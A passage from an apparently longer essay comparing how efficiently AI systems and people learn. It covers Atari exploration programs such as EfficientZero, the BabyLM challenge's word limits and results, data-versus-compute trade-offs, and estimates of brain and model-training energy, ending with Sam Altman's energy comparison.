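Burda and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) by adding a reward for novelty. They created a network with fixed random weights and trained a second network to predict its output for each screen. The predictions are accurate for screens the program has seen often and poor for new ones, so they used the size of the error as the reward. The program beat the average human score and sometimes found all 24 rooms. It used 1.97 billion frames, or about 9,100 hours of play.

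Another method, Go-Explore, keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In 2018 Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* reported over 35,000 points without domain knowledge, more than three times the previous record. The original Go-Explore returned to a place by loading a saved emulator state. A person playing in real time can't do that and would have to repeat the whole route after every failed jump.

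Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a common test set, including Montezuma's Revenge. The slowest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues cut this to 390 million frames in *Human-level Atari 200x Faster*. That is about 1,800 hours, or 18 times the Metaculus limit, though they aimed for a good score in every game, while the Metaculus question requires exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

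Other researchers approached the problem from the opposite direction, by fixing a small amount of play and seeing how well a program could do. Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Atari 100k benchmark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). A program gets 100,000 decisions per game, each lasting four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames or 1 hour and 51 minutes. This is close to the human tester's practice time. Researchers then compute a normalized score,

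(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score),

which is 0 for random play and 1, or 100 percent, for the tester's level.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye and colleagues, introduced EfficientZero, the first program to exceed that level on average with so little play. EfficientZero learns a model of the game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, a second predicts how the list will change after each action, and a third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. Before each move, the program tries possible sequences of actions in this model and picks a move based on the results.

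EfficientZero makes three changes to an earlier program, MuZero, to learn from less data. MuZero learned its model mostly from rewards and its own choices of moves, which provide little information when points are rare. First, EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with the one it computes from the actual next screen, so it can learn from every frame. Second, it predicts the total reward over several steps, without predicting exactly when each point will come. A player can often see that a paddle will miss the ball well before knowing exactly when the point will be lost. Third, it corrects for outdated experience by planning again from old situations with the current model.

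EfficientZero's mean normalized score was 194 percent and its median 109 percent. The mean is high partly because of a few extreme results. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, EfficientZero scored over 400 points and the tester about 30. Breakout alone accounts for more than 50 of the 194 percentage points. But in Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, EfficientZero scored around 100 points and the tester nearly 70,000.

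Later programs improved on this. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reported a mean of 243 percent and a median of 129 percent. Schwarzer and colleagues had shown in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) that planning isn't necessary for human-level results on the benchmark. They used a larger network, trained it many times on the same recorded experience, and periodically reset part of it to keep it from settling on what it learned first.

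All of these methods need less play because they use more computation. If EfficientZero simulates 50 steps before each decision, it imagines 5 million steps for 100,000 real ones, and it plans again when it revisits old experience. It is hundreds of times as efficient as DQN when measured in frames, but the difference would be much smaller, or disappear, if measured in operations or joules.

Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 26 games in Atari 100k. Kaiser and colleagues chose games on which existing methods could already make progress, so a program that succeeds on them within two hours may not be able to explore Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours. The Private Eye result suggests that it would need a better way to explore.

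### What people bring to a new game

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis and colleagues measured how quickly people learn four Atari games that had been difficult for neural networks. People played for about 15 minutes, and most improved within minutes. In one of the games, Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. DQN had reached only about 6 percent of the tester's level in Frostbite after 926 hours of play. People who first read the instructions or briefly watched someone else play started with higher scores than those who did neither.

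The Metaculus limit is therefore very generous by human standards. It allows 50 times as much practice as the professional tester had and hundreds of times as much as Tsividis's volunteers had, though it is about a ninth of DQN's training. A system that met the limit would improve on the programs of 2020 but could still learn far more slowly than people do.

Human players also know a lot before they start. Dubey and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a small game similar to Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door. They also made versions with the same layout and rules but different pictures, and recruited 120 people online to play each version. The players knew which keys moved the character but not what the goal was.

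In one version, plain colored blocks replaced the ladders, spikes and key, so players couldn't guess what each object did from how it looked. This more than doubled the time they needed. Other versions disguised which things were objects, or made things of the same kind look different, so that learning about one ladder no longer helped players recognize the next. In the hardest version, which combined several of these changes, the time rose from about 2 minutes to over 20. Knowing that the world consists of objects, and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than recognizing specific objects such as the key.

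The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning program on several versions of the game. Replacing the familiar pictures hardly affected its performance, because it had started with no knowledge of objects such as ladders. Much of the human advantage in this game therefore came from knowledge the designers had assumed players would have.

It is less clear how much of the overall gap this explains. People needed minutes, not hundreds of hours, for even the most heavily disguised version. But it was a small game, and the players still knew that games have goals and that dying is bad. Changing the pictures cannot remove the rest of their prior knowledge, so it cannot measure how much that knowledge helps. Counting all earlier experience as practice instead would add over 100,000 waking hours for a 20-year-old, making two hours with the game negligible.

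In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues described EMPA, a later program with some of this knowledge built in. It assumes that a game consists of objects, that some of these are agents with goals, and that contact between objects has regular effects. It learns the specific rules by playing and then uses them to plan. It learned in minutes on 90 Atari-style games, with an efficiency close to that of people. This is good evidence that such assumptions can explain fast learning in games of this type. But EMPA received a description of the objects and their positions instead of raw images, so it would fail the Metaculus requirement to learn from the screen, and it can't hold a conversation or take the SAT.

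### Two ways to meet the limit

Suppose two teams announce that they have met the Atari condition. The first has built a program for exploring pyramids, with rules about ladders, keys and skulls, and it needs 90 hours of play. The second uses a large language model that was trained on maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge. The model can already identify the room with the torch, and it needs three hours of play to learn the controls.

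The first program is sample-efficient in one game because its makers built in most of what it would otherwise have to learn. The "unified" clause is meant to exclude it, but is harder to apply now that language models can write software. A general model could write the pyramid explorer, run it for 90 hours and then give an articulate report on its progress. The question's author and two AI experts he chooses would probably vote on whether that counts as one system or two, since they settle disputes.

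The language model satisfies the "unified" clause, and its three hours of play are well under the 100-hour limit. But it may have little ability to learn a game that nobody has written about. The Atari condition limits how much a system can play but not how much it can read, whereas the original SAT condition at least limited exposure to the exam itself. In terms of Chollet's formula, the Atari condition limits part of a system's experience but not its priors.

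Reading a game's manual can replace a lot of play. In *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023), Wu and colleagues had a language model extract advice from the official manuals of Atari games and turned it into extra rewards for a reinforcement learning program. The program learned faster and scored higher. Learning from instructions is useful, and people who read the Frostbite instructions benefited in the same way. But if we measure learning by counting frames, we credit the learner with all of the improvement, although part of it came from the person who wrote the manual.

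Changing the game would prevent an AI from relying on a walkthrough, but lowering the 100-hour limit would not, because a walkthrough helps even more when there is less time to explore. *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, required an AI trained on a range of games to reach human level within an hour at a type of game it had never seen. Another option, based on Dubey's method, is to keep the rules of Montezuma's Revenge but rearrange the rooms and disguise the objects. The AI would then have to be compared with people playing the disguised version, since a standard based on the original could be ten times too strict.

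General models have already done well on unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels in *ARC-AGI-3*. That is more direct evidence about learning new games than the lack of an announcement about a 1984 game. The fact that the Metaculus question is still open is therefore a poor reason to think that general models can't learn new games quickly.

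## The BabyLM challenge: language from the number of words a child hears

Unlike the Atari condition, the BabyLM challenge limits how much text a system can read. Teams in this annual competition, which began in 2023, train language models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track, and compare them on a shared set of tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the challenge has a scientific aim, to understand how children learn language from so few words, and an engineering aim, to find training methods that need less data.

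### How many words a child hears

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the organizers' report on the first round, bases its larger limit on a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, who made day-long audio recordings of children's surroundings and analyzed them automatically. The study implies that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Over 12 years that is 24 million to 84 million words, which the organizers rounded up to 100 million. The smaller limit is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

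*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives a higher estimate of 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming a child hears 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day. At that rate, a child would pass 100 million words before age 12.

For a 2024 figure, the psychologist Michael Frank estimated lower and upper bounds on the number of words a child encounters. His code uses 100,000 words a month as the lower bound and a million a month, plus 250,000 a week after age five, as the upper bound. By age 12 the totals are 14.4 million and 235 million words, so the BabyLM limit is about seven times the lower total and a little under half the upper one.

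### The ratio to a large model's training text

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so comparing models with children requires converting tokens to words. The conversion rate can be calculated from the settings that Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) give for one of their own models in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The model processed a billion words as 1.62 billion tokens (12,330 training steps of 131,072 tokens each), or about 1.6 tokens per word.

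Meta trained Llama 2, an open-weight model released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens of text. At 1.6 tokens per word, that is 1.25 trillion words, or 12,500 times the BabyLM limit. A common rule of thumb for English, four tokens to three words, would give 15,000 times the limit. The comparison with a child depends much more on the estimate of how many words a child hears than on this conversion.

| Words a child hears by age 12 | Llama 2's training text as a multiple |
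|---|---:|
| 14.4 million (Frank's lower bound) | 87,000 |
| 24 million (low end of the BabyLM estimate) | 52,000 |
| 84 million (high end of the BabyLM estimate) | 15,000 |
| 100 million (BabyLM limit) | 12,500 |
| 235 million (Frank's upper bound) | 5,300 |

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) describes a gap of four or five orders of magnitude, which is consistent with these figures. The ratio is proportional to the amount of training text, so the multiples in the table would be ten times as large for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Even deliberately restricted models use far more text than a child hears. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) filtered its training text to match the US elementary school curriculum and still had 88 billion tokens. At 1.6 tokens per word, that is 550 times the BabyLM limit.

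### What models learn from so little text

BabyLM's main grammar test is BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Other tests come from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections, some of which require the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Before these tests, researchers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task.

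The 2023 round also included MSGS, which tests which rule a model infers when its examples fit two rules. For instance, every example with an adjective might also contain the word "the". How the model then classifies "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked" shows whether it was using the adjective or the word "the". A score of 1 means it always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

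The 2023 winner was ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel. It learns by filling in words that the training program has hidden, and each layer of the network receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers. Warstadt and colleagues compared it with the largest version of Llama 2:

| Test | ELC-BERT, 10 million words | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLiMP | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
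| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weighted total | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's higher total depends on MSGS, without which Llama 2 would have been slightly ahead. The comparison also favored the small models because researchers fine-tuned them on the GLUE tasks but gave Llama 2 only examples in its prompt, and because the organizers removed test items containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word corpus. The grammar result is still impressive. The best entry scored only about 3 percentage points below people on BLiMP, so most of the grammar the test covers evidently doesn't take a trillion words to learn.

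Knowledge of the world has proved harder to learn. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combines filling in hidden words with predicting the next word, which is how most large language models learn. With 100 million words, it scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP but only 58.4 percent on EWoK, a test of basic facts about objects, people and places on which guessing gives 50 (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). Most other entries scored close to 50 on EWoK. Models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children on a test of conversational norms that Charpentier and colleagues singled out for an award in 2025.

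GPT-BERT remained hard to beat. In 2025 the organizers limited how many times a model could reread its training text and retrained GPT-BERT under the new rule as a baseline. In the Strict track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, which learned to reconstruct text from which varying amounts had been removed, averaged 58.4. In the Strict-Small track, the winning entry was trained by hiding the words it was worst at predicting, and it beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3.

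The 2026 round has nine tests. Seven measure language skills, and two measure whether the model resembles people in which words are unexpected and in what order words are learned. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public Strict-Small ranking on September 8, with an average score of 42.25. The best model from another team scored 41.80. An AI system called Qiushi Engine autonomously carried out the research for the leading model, including the experiments. It condensed some training passages to make room for others within the word limit. Later it hid more of the nearby clues to each missing word, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

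The top models in that ranking scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, while GPT-BERT scored 81 in 2024 after training on the same number of words. The limit on repeated passes through the training text is a likely reason for the drop, although the organizers also rewrote the testing software. The 2026 models scored between 36 and 41 on a test of physical common sense, where random guessing would score 37.5.

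### Methods that failed

Thirteen of the 31 teams in 2023 tried some form of curriculum learning, which gives a model easy text first, much as adults speak simply to small children. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly another model predicted it. Most found no consistent benefit. One team systematically compared many such curricula and also found no widespread improvement, and it won an award for its negative results.

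In 2024 Hu and colleagues estimated the effect of each approach while holding the others constant. Curriculum learning lowered the average score by 3.6 points, though this effect just missed statistical significance. Building linguistic assumptions into the model lowered it by 7.3 points. Creating new training data raised it by 4.8 points, and changing what the model had to predict raised it by 4.5. Each team chose its own approach, so some of these differences may reflect the teams' skill. But in 2025 curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, and the best results again came from other methods.

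Adding images didn't help either. No entry in the 2024 image track beat the organizers' own models. The 2025 round added a track in which a larger model could teach a smaller one, for example by grading its stories. None of these entries outperformed the models in the Strict track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) merged the image and teaching tracks into the text tracks for the 2026 round.

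Since the merger, a Strict entry can learn from a teacher model that has read trillions of words, and only the words the student reads or writes count toward the limit. The student may see the teacher's internal probabilities only if the teacher's training words count too. Leaving out the teacher's training words has a parallel in human learning, because a child's word count doesn't include the words their mother has heard. But it is still a choice, and a rule that always counted the teacher's words would disqualify most teachers.

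### Replacing data with computation

Rereading a text takes more computation but adds no new words. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, placed no limit on repetition, partly because people can also keep learning from their memories. ELC-BERT made over 450 passes through the 100-million-word corpus, reading 45 billion words in total, and over 2,000 passes through the smaller corpus. Llama 2's training text was 12,500 times as long as the 100-million-word corpus, but with repetition counted, Llama 2 read less than 30 times as many words as ELC-BERT.

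Hu and colleagues found in 2024 that entries with more training compute tended to score higher. The organizers considered hundreds of passes over the training data unlike anything a child experiences, and unfair to teams with few computers. Since 2025 they have allowed at most the equivalent of ten passes, or a billion words in the Strict track. They still don't limit computation itself, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. A recursive transformer also adds computation, without adding weights, by running text through the same layers several times.

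Repetition eventually stops helping because the model overfits, memorizing details of its training text that don't carry over to new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much more other methods could improve a model trained on the same text. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured loss on unseen text, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual next tokens. The standard approach, with the best number of passes and model size they could find, reached a loss of 3.75.

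Their first improvement was stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing. They used weight decay, a method that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models kept getting better. For a model with N billion parameters, as the adjustable weights are called, the loss followed the formula

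loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43.

The first term shrinks toward zero as the model grows, so this method would not get the loss below 3.43 at any model size. The standard approach would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that loss.

The second improvement was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Models that start from different random weights learn different patterns in the same text, so together they can do better than one large model. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 limit. Extrapolating from curves fitted to a few model sizes, Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble with no limit on the number or size of its models would reach 3.17, equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

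Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member must process every prompt. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training one small model on text that the ensemble generates, mixed with the original text. One such model, with 300 million parameters, kept 83 percent of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

Training a large model on repeated passes through a small amount of text still takes extra computation. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for every token read, so a model with 1.4 billion parameters that reads 200 million tokens eight times needs about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Developers who want the most from their computation use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same text suits a model with 10 million parameters, and training it for one pass needs 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The larger model uses about 1,100 times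 as much computation. At a trillion operations per joule, training takes 3.7 kilowatt-hours for the larger model and 3.3 watt-hours for the smaller one.

The larger model also predicts text better, so its extra energy is not simply wasted. To compare models of similar skill, we can use an experiment in which Kim and colleagues further trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with repeated passes. Together the copies averaged 40.6 percent on three math tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. Each pass by all eight copies processes 32 billion tokens, so after three passes they have used more computation than the single copy. The eight copies did slightly better with far less data, but they can easily use more energy.

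The value of that trade depends on which resource is scarce. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while computation for pretraining grows fourfold, so developers have reason to make the trade. The savings are still small next to the human advantage. With a 5.17-fold saving in data, Llama 2 would have needed about 2,400 times the BabyLM limit instead of 12,500 times.

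### How fair the comparison with children is

Counting only words leaves out much of what children learn from. Frank lists three possible explanations for their efficiency: concepts they have before they learn the words, what they see and do, and their interactions with other people. A toddler who hears "cup" can usually see a cup, drop it and hear how someone reacts, while a model has to work out what cups are like from sentences about them. The poor EWoK scores are therefore weak evidence of inefficient learning, because children don't learn basic facts about objects from 100 million words alone.

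For grammar, the missing senses seem to matter less. Hu and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty. Images also haven't improved the BabyLM models, though this may only be because current networks are bad at combining pictures with text. The evidence that interaction matters is stronger. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that exposure to speech alone isn't enough. If so, the words a child hears in conversation are more useful for learning than the same words in a transcript, and a model that reads only transcripts is at a disadvantage.

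Children also start with a brain shaped by evolution, and a BabyLM model starts with a design that researchers have improved through many training runs. The word count includes neither evolution nor those runs. Nobody knows how to express these two starting points in a common unit, so their effect on the ratio is unknown.

Other differences favor the models. Their text comes divided into words, usually with punctuation, while infants have to find the words in continuous and often noisy sound. The 2023 corpus was only about 56 percent speech, and the rest included books and encyclopedia articles that no infant could follow. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported for the Russian science site N + 1 that researchers had trained a network on more realistic input, recordings of infants' language environment over a thousand days, and that its vocabulary grew as fast as real children's. The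 result suggests that a network can learn words from a realistic amount of speech without clean text, though vocabulary is only part of language.

The models' ten passes through the text are harder to classify, because children hear each sentence once, though they may replay some of it in memory. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. The word ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of how much language each learner needs, but it doesn't measure what else they need.

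### Learning from examples in a prompt

The strongest defense of language models is that their efficiency should be measured after pretraining. A large model given a definition of an invented verb and two example sentences will usually use the verb correctly, and an adult would need about as many examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Petra, the invented card player, did the same with ten sample hands. By this measure, large models are often very sample-efficient.

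They acquire this ability only after training on a great deal of text. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace fine-tuning with prompts in the BabyLM tests and concluded that models trained on so little text don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite research on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. After "Mr. Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mr." appears. In that research, induction heads developed only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, which is 16 to 31 times the BabyLM limit at 1.6 tokens per word. Other training methods might need less text, and Choshen and colleagues encourage teams to look for them.

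What a model can learn from a prompt may also depend on its pretraining text. Li and colleagues gave their elementary school models examples of problems beyond the fifth-grade curriculum. The examples improved performance on material within the curriculum but made no meaningful difference beyond it. The researchers call this elicitation rather than acquisition. Their largest model had only 5 billion parameters, however, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that much larger models can go further. The pretraining text doesn't have to be natural language. The network in *Learning to Learn a Language* could learn from natural-language prompts after pretraining only on artificial sequences, though it still needed extensive pretraining.

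An adult who learns a verb from two sentences has had a long preparation too, so the fair comparison is between that preparation and Llama 2's pretraining, or roughly 100 million words to 1.25 trillion. As with Petra's pretraining, the model's can be spread, in this case over users, because developers can copy a model, which parents can't do with a child's vocabulary. If 12,500 people use Llama 2, each person's share of its training text is 100 million words. This is a good argument that pretraining can be worthwhile, but the first copy still had to be trained on all 1.25 trillion words before anyone could use it.

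## The energy a human brain uses to learn

Word counts apply only to language, but all learning takes energy. Comparing a brain with a data center in kilowatt-hours (kWh) requires deciding how many years of a person's life to count and how much of the brain's energy use to attribute to learning.

### From a 100-hour course to 20 years of food

Neuroscientists usually estimate that an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, according to *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*. Some estimates are lower, such as the 12 watts in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*.

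*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Watts measure power and megawatt-hours measure energy, so the comparison also needs a length of time for the brain. A 20-watt brain uses 2 kWh over a 100-hour course and about 3,500 kWh, or 3.5 MWh, over 20 years. At that rate, 1,000 MWh would run about 285 brains for 20 years.

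The whole body uses about 100 watts on average, or roughly 2,060 kilocalories of food a day. At that rate, it uses 10 kWh over the course and about 17,500 kWh over 20 years. There is a case for counting the whole body, since a brain can't learn without a heart and lungs, just as a chip can't run without a power supply and cooling. But the whole-body total also includes energy for growing bones and playing football, and small children eat less than 2,060 kilocalories a day, so it is a generous estimate.

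The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites estimates that the brain takes 87 percent of the body's resting energy in newborns and 44 percent at age five. In 2014, the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined brain scans with measurements of body growth and got a higher figure for young children. They estimated that the brain's glucose use peaks at around age five, when it equals 66 percent of the body's resting energy use and 43 percent of its total energy use. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that the brain and the rest of the body compete for fuel.

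Children's higher brain energy use raises the 20-year total only moderately. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain uses glucose at twice the adult rate from about age three or four to nine. If that means 40 watts instead of 20 for six years, it adds about 1,050 kWh, for a total of 4.6 MWh. But the same review reports that six-year-olds' brains use oxygen only 25 percent faster than young adults' brains do, which would add about 260 kWh. A likely reason is that a growing brain turns some glucose into new tissue instead of burning it.

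### How much of the energy is for learning

A person's brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as it does while studying. In a 2006 review of brain imaging, Marcus Raichle and Mark Mintun estimated that a demanding task typically raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent. For a 20-watt brain, that is at most 1 extra watt, or 0.1 kWh over the 100-hour course. The brain would have used the other 1.9 kWh without the course.

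The brain uses most of its energy to keep neurons ready and send signals between them. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* estimates that neurons use 75 to 80 percent of the brain's energy. Transmitting signals across synapses, the connections between neurons, takes 44 percent of the neurons' share. Firing takes 16 percent, maintaining the resting voltage takes 15 percent, and general upkeep takes 25 percent.

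William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently in a 2021 study. They defined computation as the work a neuron does to combine its incoming signals. They estimated that computation in the human cortex takes about 0.1 watts and communication takes about 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* uses this ratio to argue that it may be more efficient for a few neurons to fire a lot than for many to fire a little.

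At 0.1 watts, 20 years of computation would take 17.5 kWh. It would be unfair to compare that number with a data center's electricity use, because computers also use much of their energy to move data. The number doesn't isolate learning either, because computation in Levy and Calvert's sense includes everything the cortex does, such as recognizing a face.

A more direct approach is to estimate the energy it takes to change synapses, since neuroscientists think these changes store most of what the brain learns. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski estimated from data on rats that this takes 4.0 to 11.2 percent as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, the main kind of signaling between neurons. If the same percentages apply to all synaptic transmission in a human brain, changing synapses takes about 0.3 to 0.8 watts, which adds up to 30 to 80 watt-hours during the course and 50 to 140 kWh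 in 20 years. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* similarly found, in a mathematical model of human and macaque synapses, that synaptic change uses at most 1 to 10 percent as much energy as the neurons' electrical activity, unless synapses are implausibly noisy.

Experiments on fruit flies suggest that learning can use much more energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes an experiment in which researchers trained flies to form a long-term memory and then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20 percent sooner than untrained ones. In another experiment, flies doubled their sugar consumption while forming a long-term memory. These experiments measured whole animals, so the results may include energy use that a model of synapses leaves out. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* says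 that nobody knows why some kinds of memory take flies so much energy. The possible reasons it mentions are making proteins, transporting them to synapses, building new synapses, and replay, in which the brain repeats earlier activity.

The 100-hour boundary also excludes replay, in which the brain continues to process a lesson after it ends, including during sleep. On the other hand, the student's synapses would also have changed during 100 hours of watching television. The extra energy that the course required could therefore be more or less than 30 to 80 watt-hours.

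Learning can also save energy later. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* measured glucose inside particular neurons of freely moving mice. The neurons used less glucose for a task as the mice learned it, and more again when the mice had to relearn it. If human brains work the same way, the energy a student saves each time they use a skill offsets part of the energy they used to learn it.

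### What it takes to train a model

Few AI companies publish the energy they use for training, but some developers publish GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training.) The energy is then

GPU-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead.

Server overhead covers the other equipment in the computer room, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Facility overhead, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), covers cooling and losses in the building's power supply.

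Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, applied this method to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger base model has 32 billion parameters and took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The researchers measured the chips' power several times a second, and their totals imply an average of 647 watts. They used a server overhead of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2, so

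1,120,912 × 0.647 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 1.51 million kWh.

This is as much as 432 brains use in 20 years, or 86 whole bodies.

The estimate depends on the assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, recommends using a chip's maximum rated power when no measurement is available. It calls the result an upper bound because chips typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their rating. But its formula omits server overhead, and for the Olmo model, with chips rated at 700 watts, it gives only 0.94 million kWh. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the development of a speech model called Moshi and gives a total of 3.35 to 6.04 million kWh, depending on how heavily the chips were loaded and how efficient the building was.

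The researchers also have to decide which runs to count. The final training runs for all the Olmo 3 models took 1.9 GWh, but the whole project took about 12.3 GWh, including experiments, failed runs and generating artificial training data. Development accounted for 82 percent of the GPU-hours, excluding those spent on the artificial data. That is probably not unusual, since Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of financial disclosures in which final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three AI companies. These experiments resemble the search for Quill's design more than a student's homework, so whether to count them depends on whether the comparison also counts human evolution.

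After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions or reason, a stage called post-training. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took 5,659 kWh for the version that follows instructions and 98,464 kWh for the version that reasons at length before answering. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model generated answers averaging over 10,000 tokens for a program to grade. Generating these answers is the same operation as inference, but here it was part of learning, and it took 87 percent of the reasoning version's post-training energy.

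*Apertus 1.5* (2026), published in October by the Swiss open-model project Apertus, reports that training took about 2 million GPU-hours and 1.1 GWh, compared with about 5 GWh for Apertus 1.0. At the stated 560 watts per chip, 2 million GPU-hours come to 1.12 GWh, so the published total seems to leave out overhead. Version 1.5 started with pretrained models and added abilities such as understanding images, so the 1.1 GWh covers only part of the training behind its skills. Both rounds together took about 6 GWh.

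The Apertus project also reports a training stage in which its 8-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt and was trained to favor those that another model rated most helpful. The stage took less than 12 hours on 96 chips, or at most 645 kWh before overhead.

| What the total covers | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---:|
| Brain, 100-hour course | 2 |
| Whole body, 100-hour course | 10 |
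| Preference training for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, chips only | Up to 645 |
| Brain, 20 years | 3,500 |
| Post-training for Olmo 3 32B, instruction version | 5,659 |
| Whole body, 20 years | 17,500 |
| Post-training for Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | 98,464 |
| Olmo 3 32B base model | 1.5 million |
| All Olmo 3 models, including experiments | 12.3 million |

Leading companies' models take more energy to train, but most of the available figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the final training run for xAI's Grok 4 took about 310 GWh. That would power 88,000 brains for 20 years, or about 18,000 whole bodies. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Epoch AI, updated July 2026) compares the run to the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

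A kilowatt-hour of food is also not quite equivalent to one of electricity, because power plants lose much of the energy in their fuel. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* estimates that Moshi's 5.2 GWh of electricity required about 19 GWh of primary energy, which is energy in its original form, such as fuel. Food also requires energy beyond what it contains, including for fertilizer, transport and cooking. A full comparison would count the power plants' losses and this additional energy for food, but the figures of 17,500 kWh for a body and 1.5 million kWh for a model leave them out.

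### Altman's comparison

On February 20, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question about AI's energy use by comparing AI training with human training. He was speaking at Express Adda, an Indian Express event in New Delhi, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Altman preferred to compare how much energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question. By that standard, he said, AI had "probably" caught up already.

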